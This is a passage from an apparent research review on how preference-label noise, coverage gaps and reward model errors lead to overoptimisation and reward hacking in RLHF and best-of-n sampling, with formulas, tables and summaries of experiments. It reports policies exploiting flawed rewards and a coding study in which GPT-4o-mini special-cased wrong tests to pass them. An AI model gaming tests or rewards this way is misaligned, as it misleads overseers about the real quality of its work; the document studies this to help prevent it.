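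Best-of-n is less exposed to extreme errors than reinforcement learning because it can make no answer more than $n$ times as likely as before. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that the proxy reward under best-of-n grows at most in proportion to $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$, where $\theta$ is 2 for normal tails and below 1 for heavy ones. For reinforcement learning, they recommend penalising the Rényi divergence from the starting policy, which increases far more than KL divergence when a rare answer becomes common. If the trained policy gives answers 1% of the time that the starting policy gave one time in a billion, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 11.5 nats, while the KL divergence is 0.15 nats. In their experiments, the Rényi penalty kept proxy and gold rewards closer together than a KL penalty did.

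It is unclear how often reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models on random tokens and on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, apart from an ambiguous result on random tokens. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, and the best one scored 2.24. The chat model was very unlikely to write that sequence, so training it to do so 1% of the time would move it 13 nats of KL divergence from the original and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed but do not prove it, since light-tailed scores do not guarantee light-tailed errors and a search can cover only a tiny fraction of possible sequences. If the errors are light-tailed, the declines that Gao and colleagues observed need another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think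 the explanation is that error and quality are not independent.

### Errors that depend on the answer

Raising the score threshold can select worse answers even when the reward model's errors average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution and only mediocre answers, those within one standard deviation of the mean, have errors. These errors are normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. Answers that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, but those that score above 4 average only 0.32, because nearly all of them are mediocre answers with large positive errors. As the threshold rises further, the average climbs slowly towards 1, not to zero as Kwa and colleagues state, because the better mediocre answers need smaller errors to pass.

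*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) covers tasks in which every answer is simply right or wrong. Suppose that the scores of right answers are normal with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers are normal with mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-n first improves and then deteriorates. The turning point is roughly at

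$$n^{\star} = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

With a difference of 1 between the means and $\sigma_c = 1$, the turning point is near $n = 7$ if $\sigma_w$ is 1.5 and near 3,000 if $\sigma_w$ is 1.25. The formula gives only an order of magnitude, but the turning points differ far more than the reward model's accuracy on pairs of one right and one wrong answer, which is 71% in the first case and 73% in the second. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes checking for this kind of failure directly by estimating how true quality varies with score rank in a pool of candidates, then using the estimate to decide whether to limit $n$. The check needs a finished reward model and verified answers from the policy, so it cannot be done with preference labels alone.

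Reward model errors do more damage when they come from a feature that the policy can add to any answer. If the reward model overrates long answers, for example, the policy can learn to write long answers to every prompt. When errors are unrelated to anything else about an answer, the policy has no pattern to learn and can only find overrated answers by sampling separately for each prompt.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two ways a reward model can go wrong about length. In the first, informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so the reward model learns to reward length itself. Optimisation then makes answers longer but no better, and the effort is wasted, as with independent errors. In the second, length indicates quality throughout the training data but not beyond the lengths found there. They call this second case extremal Goodhart and expect it to be the main cause of the declines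 in their experiments.

In a small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a policy has three possible answers to a prompt, and the proxy reward puts 60% of its weight on quality and 40% on a spurious feature.

| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Spurious feature | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
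| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This reward model orders 92% of random pairs of different answers correctly. If its errors were normal and independent, about 94% of any proxy gain would be real. Instead, the average quality under best-of-n rises from 0.74 to a peak of 0.84 at $n = 4$, drops below its starting level at $n = 19$, and reaches 0.47 at $n = 100$. Someone who checked the labels for feature skew might have seen that the reward model was likely to favour the feature, but could not have seen that the policy's rare answers combine a lot of the feature with low quality.

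### What one misleading comparison can do

Rare answers, such as the third one here, are also the ones about which preference data give the least information. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate how bad the outcome can be if all one knows is the correlation $\rho$ between proxy and true reward on the starting policy's answers. They count as reward hacking only outcomes in which true reward falls below that of the starting policy. With both rewards scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over that policy's answers, the true gain is at least

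$$\rho\,g - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2},$$

where $g$ is the proxy gain and $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the policy has moved.

In the normal model with equal quality spread and error, $\rho$ is 0.71 and the first term is exactly the true gain from best-of-n. The second term allows for the worst errors consistent with that correlation. The guaranteed gain is 0.31 for best-of-2 and turns negative at $n = 13$. For best-of-16, the same correlation could mean a true gain of 1.25 or a loss of 0.19. If the new policy gives answers that the starting policy never gave, there is no guarantee.

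Poor coverage can cause this kind of failure even when annotators behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, prove this for methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train the policy on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model. In their first proposition, a policy starts with equal probability on each of three answers, whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1. The dataset covers a good answer, A, very well but contains only one comparison involving a poor answer, C.

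If C is one point worse than A, an annotator will still prefer C 27% of the time. Nothing in the data contradicts that label when it occurs, because the many other comparisons of A are with the remaining answer and provide little information about how A compares with C. Training lowers the loss on the misleading pair by making C more likely relative to A, and the resulting policy gives C a high probability.

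Rashidinejad and Tian show that, with a probability of at least $1/(e(1+e))$, or about 10%, the policy loses more than 0.15 points of true reward compared with the best policy of its type. This bound is the 27% chance of a misleading label multiplied by 37%, which matches the minimum probability that a comparison with frequency $1/N$ appears exactly once in a dataset of $N$ comparisons. More data therefore does not remove the risk if the poor answer becomes correspondingly rarer. A loss of 0.15 is substantial here because the policies in the proof must give every answer a probability between 16% and 58%, which limits the largest possible loss to about 0.42.

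Staying close to the starting policy does not help, because that policy already gives C a probability of one third. C is rare only in the dataset, and a KL penalty discourages answers that are rare under the starting policy, regardless of how often annotators have judged them. This matters whenever developers reuse data they collected from other models. Rashidinejad and Tian note that earlier guarantees for one of the methods they study assume data from the starting policy.

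Their second proposition covers the opposite case, in which the starting policy is already the best of its type and often gives a good answer that the dataset barely covers. If that answer happens to be labeled as the worse one, training makes the policy worse by more than 0.1 points, again with a probability of at least 10%. Adding a term that makes all chosen answers more likely doesn't prevent this.

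These are worst cases, and each of the three answers has its own parameter. A language model instead generalises from similar answers, so other comparisons could correct a misleading label on C or spread its effect to answers like C. Developers can still apply the propositions by checking, before training, how often the starting policy gives kinds of answer that appear in only a few comparisons. A single wrong label can be enough to cause the problem, so the overall share of wrong labels would not reveal it.

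### Equal accuracy, different outcomes

Wen and colleagues tested whether accuracy predicts the damage from optimisation. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B on the same pool of about 105,000 pairs, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model served as the gold model with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 combinations. The policy, also Llama 3 8B, answered 2,733 prompts. The researchers optimised it with best-of-n, using up to 1,280 candidates per prompt, and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, without a KL penalty. They measured success as the gold reward gained by optimising the proxy, divided by the gain from optimising the gold model itself.

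The rank correlation between accuracy and success was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. To work out what relationship to expect, Wen and colleagues assumed normal quality and independent normal errors. They derived a pair of equations that link accuracy to the share of the proxy gain that is real, and solved them numerically. The arctan formula gives a simpler solution. If the reward model orders a share $a$ of pairs correctly, the real share of the gain is

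$$\cos^2(\pi a),$$

or 10% at an accuracy of 60%, 35% at 70%, 65% at 80% and 90% at 90%. Small differences in accuracy should thus have large effects, but no value above one half should lead to a decline.

The results did not follow this curve. When the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, the gold reward hardly fell for any proxy as best-of-n optimisation continued. When the gold model was trained with 15% of labels flipped, the gold reward fell noticeably for nearly all proxies, even though some of them were about as accurate as those in the first case. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to Goodhart effects other than the regressional one.

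Some of the departure could be an artefact of scale, because the scores were normalised before the real share was estimated. If both reward models were given the same standard deviation, the expected value at 75% accuracy would be 71% instead of 50%. But rescaling cannot turn a rising curve into a falling one. Swapping which of two reward models counted as gold also often changed the outcome. No formula that uses accuracy alone can account for this, because the two models agree on the same share of pairs whichever one counts as gold.

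How well accuracy predicted success also depended on the pairs used to test it. For PPO, accuracy was most predictive on pairs whose chosen answer ranked near the top and whose rejected answer ranked in the middle. For best-of-n, it was most predictive on pairs with a middling chosen answer and a poor rejected one. Wen and colleagues suggest that errors among the best answers matter more for PPO because it optimises harder.

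Further tests varied the reward models' size or amount of training data instead of label noise. Accuracy correlated markedly less with success when the models differed in data than when they differed in size. This is discouraging for prediction from label statistics, which describe differences in data. PPO seemed more predictable with a moderate KL penalty. The rank correlation rose from 0.48 without a penalty to 0.67 at a penalty strength of 0.05, but much of this rise may be chance, since the main experiment gave 0.61 without a penalty.

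### Reward variance and the speed of training

A policy may also end up with poor answers because it learns too slowly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues study reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores over the policy's own answers to one prompt. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely to the extent that its score exceeds the policy's average. If all the answers the policy is likely to give have nearly the same score, training changes the policy very slowly, even if the scores rank those answers perfectly.

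Their first theorem states that the time a policy needs to raise its expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time. This limit applies to both the gold reward and the proxy. Their second theorem shows that a policy can improve arbitrarily slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model if the reward variance is very low. But the policy improves quickly with a model that scores a single good answer much higher than the rest and misorders almost everything else, provided that the policy already gives the good answer with reasonable probability.

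Because of this condition, the best reward model depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues construct two reward models that each single out a different good answer. A policy that often gives the first answer and almost never the second learns quickly from the reward model that singles out the first, and extremely slowly from the other. The reverse holds if the policy often gives the second answer and almost never the first.

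The main experiment used five reward models, each trained with a different share of preference pairs sampled from the starting policy, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers from other models. A larger reward model, treated as the gold standard, labeled all the pairs. A sixth reward model was the gold model with its scores moved closer together but kept in the same order.

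| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold model | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in gold reward was 0.83. The correlation between accuracy and that gain was negative, at −0.28 when accuracy was measured on the policy's answers and −0.51 on UltraFeedback answers. The policy improved more slowly with the squeezed gold model than with less accurate reward models. In the first two passes, training on one of the proxies raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself.

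Six reward models are a small sample for a correlation. Reward variance and accuracy on the policy's answers put the first five in exactly the same order, so either could explain their ranking. Only the sixth model, which is artificial, separates the two explanations. The experiment does, however, connect reward variance to the share of preference pairs that come from the policy itself, which developers know before they train anything. Replacing UltraFeedback pairs with pairs from the policy doubled the reward variance.

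Reward variance is defined independently of label variance, so annotators may agree completely on pairs from other models while the reward model barely distinguishes the policy's own answers. Reward variance depends on the units of the scores, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

High reward variance speeds up optimisation but doesn't make it safe, because errors increase the variance just as quality differences do. In the normal model, reward variance is $\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2$. If $\sigma_q = 0.25$ and $\sigma_e = 1$, the variance is 1.06, and 94% of it comes from error. Early in training, the change in gold reward depends on the covariance between proxy and gold scores over the policy's answers, which researchers have since used to forecast training runs.

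In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues tested public reward models with several starting policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, and the gold reward did not rise correspondingly. In the main experiment, the early advantage of training on a proxy did not last. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner than it did under direct training on the gold reward, and sometimes fell.

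## Experiments that alter the preference data

Razin and colleagues changed which models had written the compared answers and got reward models that differed in reward variance. Other researchers have changed the number of labels, the share that are wrong, or what the wrong ones have in common. Existing datasets differ in many ways at once, so comparing them rarely shows which difference matters, but changing one property and repeating the training can. Nearly all such experiments use simulated annotators, because the researchers then know the right label for every pair and can corrupt as many labels as they like.

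### How the gold reward rises and falls

The 2022 experiments of Gao and colleagues became the model for much of this work. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. They fitted proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters to its labels, then optimised policies against the proxies. With scores shifted so that the starting policy averages zero, two formulas describe how the gold reward changes with $d$, the square root of the KL distance:

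$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Under best-of-n, $\alpha$ is the initial gain per unit of distance, and $\beta$ determines how quickly that gain shrinks as distance grows. The gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL distance. Halving $\beta$ doubles both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs. Under reinforcement learning, the gold reward returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL distance of its peak. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it cannot hold for very light optimisation.

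Gao and colleagues' forecast for best-of-n up to n = 60,000 fitted well. This was a smaller extrapolation than it sounds, because raising n from 1,000 to 60,000 increased $d$ only from 2.4 to 3.2.

They suggest that errors unrelated to quality lower $\alpha$, while $\beta$ mostly reflects errors on answers unlike the training data. $\beta$ fell as reward models got larger, smoothly enough to predict the peak gold reward from the size of the reward model.

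The amount of data had a less regular effect. In runs with a 12-million-parameter reward model, more comparisons led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them barely improved the gold reward. Larger reward models did not need many fewer comparisons than small ones to pass this threshold, though Gao and colleagues caution that other internal findings contradicted this. Training four times on the same comparisons left the gold reward unchanged, while training once on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

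The formula for reinforcement learning also yields a prediction about fresh labels. Suppose developers divide a run into $k$ equal stages and collect new labels on the current policy's answers before each stage. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same throughout and the distances add up, the final gold reward is higher by $\beta d \log k$, or about $1.4\beta d$ for four stages. Only the $\beta$ term changes, so fresh labels should reduce the damage from unfamiliar answers but not the waste from independent errors. Gao and colleagues left testing this prediction to future work.

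Wrong labels cannot explain the declines in these experiments, because the answer with the higher gold score always won the comparison. The proxies generalised imperfectly from a limited number of correct labels, so reward hacking can occur even with a noise rate of zero. Using a simulated gold standard may hide some reward hacking, because the gold model was the same kind of network as the proxies and may share their errors. A policy that exploited a shared error would appear to have improved. The experiments also exclude cases in which people choose an answer that only seems to do what they wanted.

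### Random noise and the number of pairs

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* combines two levels of random noise, 0% and 25%, with dataset sizes of 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 and 80,000 pairs. For each of the eight combinations, the researchers trained four reward models, each with only 44 million parameters, from different random seeds. AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, supplied the correct labels. The researchers then applied best-of-n to 800 prompts, using 12,600 answers per prompt from a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters.

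Hacking was more pronounced with noise and more apparent with fewer pairs. The researchers present these results as curves, without effect sizes, but a rough calculation suggests that random noise might act like a loss of data. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the better answer wins 75% of comparisons and loses 25%, so its lead is half of what it would be with perfect labels. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as much data, so 80,000 labels with 25% noise would be about as useful as 20,000 correct ones. However, the amount of noise that reward models tolerate differs between datasets.

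The results fit this account only in part. With the larger datasets, true quality sometimes fell as soon as best-of-n had more than one answer to choose from. The researchers define reward hacking as a fall in true quality after a peak, so an immediate decline does not count as hacking, even though it is worse for users. They suggest that a reward model trained on few pairs may produce a misleading gain at small n, while the errors of one trained on many pairs may appear immediately. In some runs with 25% noise, at 20,000 and 80,000 pairs, true quality fell or stayed flat at first and then rose at large n, a pattern they call reward grokking.

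They also offer a theorem that, under best-of-n, the average of any bounded true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. If this were right, a developer who saw quality rise and then fall would know that a larger n could not help.

The theorem is too general as stated. Suppose that, ranked by proxy score, the bottom 50% of answers are bad, the next 40% are good, and the top 10% are bad except for the top 0.1% of all answers, which are good. Best-of-n then picks a good answer 40% of the time at n = 1, 61% at n = 3, 5% at n = 45 and 63% at n = 1,000. The theorem holds if true quality, plotted against proxy rank, has at most one turning point. This is a condition on the reward model's errors, which a developer would have to check with gold scores.

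### Labels from a narrow range of behaviour

Changing which behaviour annotators compare can matter even when the number of comparisons stays the same. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using HalfCheetah, a simulation in which a two-legged robot learns to run. In each round, the policy trained, a simulated annotator compared pairs of short clips of its behaviour, and the researchers updated the reward model. They varied the total amount of policy training up to 8 million steps. With more training between rounds, more of the clips showed skilled running.

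The researchers then froze each reward model and used it to train new policies from scratch. For each amount of training, they ran the whole procedure ten times and trained five new policies on each resulting reward model. The original policies did better with more training, but the new ones did worse.

McKinney and colleagues think the range of the clips explains this. With 1 million steps, the clips ranged from poor to good running. With 8 million, most showed good running, and few showed the transition from poor to good. A new policy starts out behaving poorly, and a reward model trained on these clips has learned little about poor behaviour. The experiment does not test this explanation directly. The simulated annotator followed the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so if the clips from later training were closer in quality, their labels would also have been noisier. The effect did not clearly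 appear in the simpler grid environments they also tried.

In one of those environments, the results of retraining depended heavily on the design of the reward model. The policy earned reward for staying in one of two connected rooms, so the clips contained little behaviour from the other room. With a single reward model, some new policies did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. With the average of five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Single models sometimes gave very high scores to places in the other room, and averaging reduced these scores. The original policies performed about the same in both cases, so only retraining exposed the problem.

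In the 2019 experiments on summarisation, by contrast, comparing the policy's own answers as it improved helped. The findings are compatible because labels that closely follow one policy cover its behaviour well but may cover a new policy's behaviour poorly. The failure may be milder in language models, which start from a pretrained state rather than from random movements, but developers who reuse another model's preference data take a similar risk.

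### Errors that share a pattern

In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2022), Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues confined the labeling errors to one kind of output, whereas random errors fall on every kind. They turned Sudoku into a text-generation task, in which a small language model received the first 36 to 80 numbers of a valid grid and had to supply the rest. The reward came from a classifier trained on a million complete grids labeled "valid" or "invalid", so it learned from labels on single outputs, not from preference pairs. Half of the grids were labeled "valid", but 500 of these, or 0.05% of all the examples, were invalid. Those 500 were the only grids in the dataset that ended in 7.

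The classifier classified 99.3% of test grids correctly, but it accepted all 1,000 random invalid grids ending in 7 that it was given. During reinforcement learning, the average reward rose above 0.8, which should have meant that more than 80% of outputs were valid. But fewer than 15% were valid at any point in training, and about 85% came to end in 7. A model that only imitated the 500,000 grids labelled valid, 500 of them wrongly, completed 74.7% of its grids correctly. The wrong labels did little harm until the policy was rewarded for producing the feature those 500 grids shared.

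Feature skew, measured as a difference in frequency, would have given little warning. A final 7 occurred in 0.1% of the grids labelled valid and in none of those labelled invalid, a difference of 0.1 percentage points. Of the grids ending in 7, 100% were labelled valid, compared with about 50% of all other grids, but this is easy to check only for someone who already suspects the last digit.

The wrong labels had such a large effect partly because no correct labels contradicted them. In an ordinary collection of a million grids, about one in nine, or 111,000, would end in 7. If half of these were valid, labelling 500 of the invalid ones "valid" would raise the share labelled valid by less than half a percentage point. The noise rate would still be 0.05% and every error would still involve a final 7, but the labels would give the classifier little evidence that a final 7 indicates validity.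 The experiment therefore combines a systematic error with a gap in coverage that greatly increased the error's effect.

Pang and colleagues claim only that such failures can happen with reasonable settings, not that they usually do. They compare their results with imitation rather than with a classifier trained on 500 randomly chosen errors, so the experiment does not measure how much of the damage came from the shared ending. For the Sudoku runs, they also chose the KL penalty strength that gave the highest proxy reward, which favours hacking when the proxy is flawed.

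### Correct labels that teach the wrong rule

Two further versions of the Sudoku experiment contained no wrong labels at all.

| Pattern in the training grids | Wrong labels | Classifier accuracy | Valid outputs during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mislabelled grids ended in 7 | 0.05% | 99.3% | under 15% |
| Nearly all invalid grids repeated a number in the last row | none | 99.9% | about 7% |
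| Every grid ended in 1 | none | 96.5% | under 10% |

In the second version, 99.9% of the invalid grids had a repeated number in the last row, which a valid grid never has. Checking only that row would therefore classify 99.95% of the grids correctly, so learning the other rules of Sudoku could barely improve the classifier's accuracy. The policy learned to avoid repeats in the last row, but 92.8% of its outputs with no repeats there broke some other rule. The classifier gave these wrong grids an average reward of 0.983, barely less than the 0.999 for correct ones.

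In the third version, all the training grids ended in 1. The classifier accepted only 1 of 1,000 invalid grids with that ending, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids with other endings. This failure could not show up in held-out accuracy, because all the test grids ended in 1 too.

Pang and colleagues found similar failures with real annotations. In one experiment, they used experts' error markings on Chinese–English translations to train a model that scored each word, then trained a translation system to get high scores. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as free of error. After training, more than three quarters of translations contained an ellipsis, and a standard measure of agreement with reference translations had fallen from 23.1 to 21.0 or less, despite a fairly strong KL penalty. In another run, the system overused the word "conduct", writing, for example, that countries "conduct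 the evidence" of a virus. "Conduct" made up only 0.01% of the words in the annotated data, and about 95% of its occurrences were free of marked errors.

These percentages would have been hard to use as a warning. Many ordinary words probably have error-free rates of 95% or more in professional translations, and a policy will overuse few of them. Policies from separate runs on the same kind of data also overused different words and phrases, including "in accordance with" in one run. It may have been possible to predict from the labels that the scoring model would reward some harmless-looking words, but not which ones the policy would overuse.

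Gaps in coverage can be easier to spot. In a summarisation experiment, the shortest summary with a human label was seven tokens long. The policy was rewarded for summaries that were faithful to the source articles, and it mostly produced summaries of one or two tokens, which were too short to contain anything unfaithful. Counting the lengths of the labelled summaries before training would have revealed the gap, but not that the reward function would score such short summaries highly.

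### Cause and correlation in robot tasks

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) found the same problem with preference pairs. The experiments used three simulated robot tasks: Reacher, in which an arm moves to a target; Feeding, in which it brings a spoon of food to a person's mouth; and Itch Scratching. Each preference pair compared two recorded attempts at a task, and the labels came from a known true reward. The table compares policies trained on the learned reward with policies trained on the true one.

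| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one, so poor optimisation was not the cause. In Feeding, for example, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 under that reward, while the policy that actually fed the person scored 124.

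In the recorded Feeding attempts, the robot almost always approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further towards the face nearly always brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction without limit, and the optimised policy pushed the spoon towards the back of the head and sometimes beyond it. In the Reacher training data, fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward, and the arm learned to fold up and spin.

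Each reward model in the table learned from 52,326 pairs, exactly the number that 324 recordings can form. The 1,770 test pairs likewise came from 60 recordings. The number of training pairs seems ample for networks with two small hidden layers, but a dataset can contain many comparisons and little variety. If none of the 324 recordings shows a spoon behind someone's head, another label on the same recordings adds no information about that case.

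Removing misleading features from the reward model's input sometimes helped. The true reward in Reacher depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used. When Tien and colleagues withheld joint angles and speeds from the reward model, the policy improved dramatically, and each irrelevant feature they left in made it worse. Removing irrelevant features did not help in Feeding, because the misleading feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, was also the one that mattered. In Itch Scratching, neither more data nor a larger reward model was enough. The policy improved greatly only when the reward model had an additional input recording whether the robot had just scratched successfully. No statistic of the labels would have suggested this change, because it concerned what the reward model could observe.

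### Random noise among misleading features

Tien and colleagues then added noise by simulating four kinds of annotator. The first chose according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of always picking the better attempt. The second gave less weight to the earlier parts of an attempt, the third skipped pairs in which both attempts were poor, and the fourth flipped 10% of its labels at random. Policies trained on the resulting rewards did much worse than those trained on rewards learned from perfect labels, although the reward models' test accuracy remained high. With the first and third annotators, accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels.

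Random errors can therefore do more than slow learning down. Tien and colleagues found that rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect labels when measured on the recorded attempts, but further from it when measured on the behaviour of the optimised policies.

A likely reason is that very few pairs distinguish the right rule from a misleading one. In Feeding, only pairs that include an attempt that overshoots the mouth can provide evidence that moving further is not always better. If a dataset contains five such pairs, two wrong labels cancel most of their evidence, while the thousands of other pairs fit both rules equally well. The damage from a random error then depends on which pair is mislabeled, which the overall error rate does not reflect.

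As a remedy, Tien and colleagues penalised the policy for moving away from the behaviour in the training data. This made performance even worse, because the policy learned to exploit the model that estimated the penalty.

### Correct outcomes with suspect reasoning

A coding experiment with GPT-4o-mini examined errors that a label on the final outcome cannot capture. The researchers gave the model short programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating that input as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack. When instructed to pass the tests even if this required special cases, the model produced hacks in 28% of its solutions. The researchers filtered out the hacks, checked the remaining solutions by hand, and trained the model on them without the instruction. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked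 more often than before, although it had trained only on honest solutions.

The reasoning before the solutions may explain the result. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, and about a third stated an intention to pass them, even though the final program was honest. Training on these texts without the instruction taught the model to think about the tests unprompted. Hacking decreased when the researchers kept the instruction during training. Training on the same data without the instruction increased hacking in GPT-4o. It reduced hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which hacked often to begin with, but by less than training with the instruction did.

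This experiment trained the model directly on selected outputs and used no reward model, so it is evidence about preference labels only by analogy. It was also small, with 146 training examples and one type of task. But a preference label also applies to a whole answer. If a developer trains on the chosen answers, everything in them becomes more likely, including parts that the annotator ignored or never saw. The developer could not detect this from the agreement rate, even if annotators agreed perfectly about which answer is better.

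### Why the noise rate is not enough

The difference between random and systematic noise is clearest for a single feature. Suppose a flaw always makes an answer worse and appears in only three comparisons, each time in just one of the two answers. If 25% of labels are wrong at random, there is a 16% chance that most of the three labels favour the flawed answer. A typical dataset contains many rare features, so some flaws will look like strengths by chance. With eight times as much data, the flaw would appear in 24 comparisons, and the chance that most labels favour it would drop to 0.2%. The largest dataset in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* is eight times the size of the smallest.

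Now suppose that annotators label everything else correctly but always prefer the response with this flaw. All 24 labels are wrong, but the noise rate in a dataset of 80,000 pairs is only 0.03%. More data of the same kind would only add more labels in favour of the flaw. A reward model trained on the dataset with 25% noise would probably penalise the flaw, while one trained on the dataset with 0.03% noise would reward it. A noise rate is therefore of little use for predicting reward hacking unless one also knows whether the errors share a pattern and how many correct labels contradict that pattern.

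Developers can check how often answers with a given feature beat answers without it, and trusted labels for a sample of those pairs would show how often the annotators were wrong. But developers have to identify the feature before they can run this check. The researchers knew to check for the final 7 because they had planted it, whereas nobody had singled out ellipses before the translation system began to overuse them.

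Much of this evidence comes from small reward models, such as Tien and colleagues' networks with two hidden layers and the language models with 44 million parameters in the tests of random noise. Larger reward models were harder to overoptimise in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which went up to 3 billion parameters, and may also be less likely to score a whole grid by its last digit. The simulated annotators are a more serious limitation because they make whatever errors the researchers choose. Such experiments can show what effect a pattern of errors would have, but not how often human annotators produce it.

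## Annotator disagreement and near-equal answers in collected data

Labels from real annotators can't be checked against known correct answers, so the usual sign of a doubtful label is a split vote. Split votes would help predict reward model errors if the reward model went wrong on the same pairs. Whether it does depends on why the annotators disagreed. One of them may have made a mistake, such as overlooking a false claim or clicking the wrong button, in which case there is still a right order for the reward model to learn. The answers may be so close in quality that the choice is nearly random, and then ranking them wrongly matters little. Or the annotators may want different things, such as a short reply or a thorough one, so that no single order is right for everyone.

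### What annotators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied the individual votes behind two datasets whose makers had released only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four annotators judged each pair, and they could call a tie or mark a preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference between the two answers' ratings as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

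One study counted a pair as divisive if annotators preferred different answers, unless every vote was a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divisive. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. The public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so label variance computed from it will be too low.

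The researchers then read samples of divisive pairs and noted likely causes of the disagreement, often more than one per pair. The table lists some of the most common causes.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

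They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not annotator error. The table supports this less firmly than it seems to. Its category "Errors in an answer" covers false or garbled content that some annotators missed or minded less, but not wrong clicks, which leave no trace in the text. If the two answers differ in length, a reader looking for a reason will attribute the disagreement to length, even if a wrong click caused it.

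Slips could also account for much of the disagreement, though probably not all of it. If four annotators each slip on 10% of pairs, at least one will dissent on 34% of pairs where the better answer is obvious, which is not far from MultiPref's 39%. But slips at that rate would leave a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.64 on a two-way choice, and MultiPref's was only 0.27. This comparison is rough because MultiPref's figure also takes ties and strength of preference into account.

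### Decisive scores for divisive pairs

Pairwise accuracy is a poor test of whether reward models err more on divisive pairs, because a model that sides with the majority on a 3–1 vote still contradicts a quarter of the votes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore measured how strongly reward models favour one answer over the other. They trained models from Llama 3 8B and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

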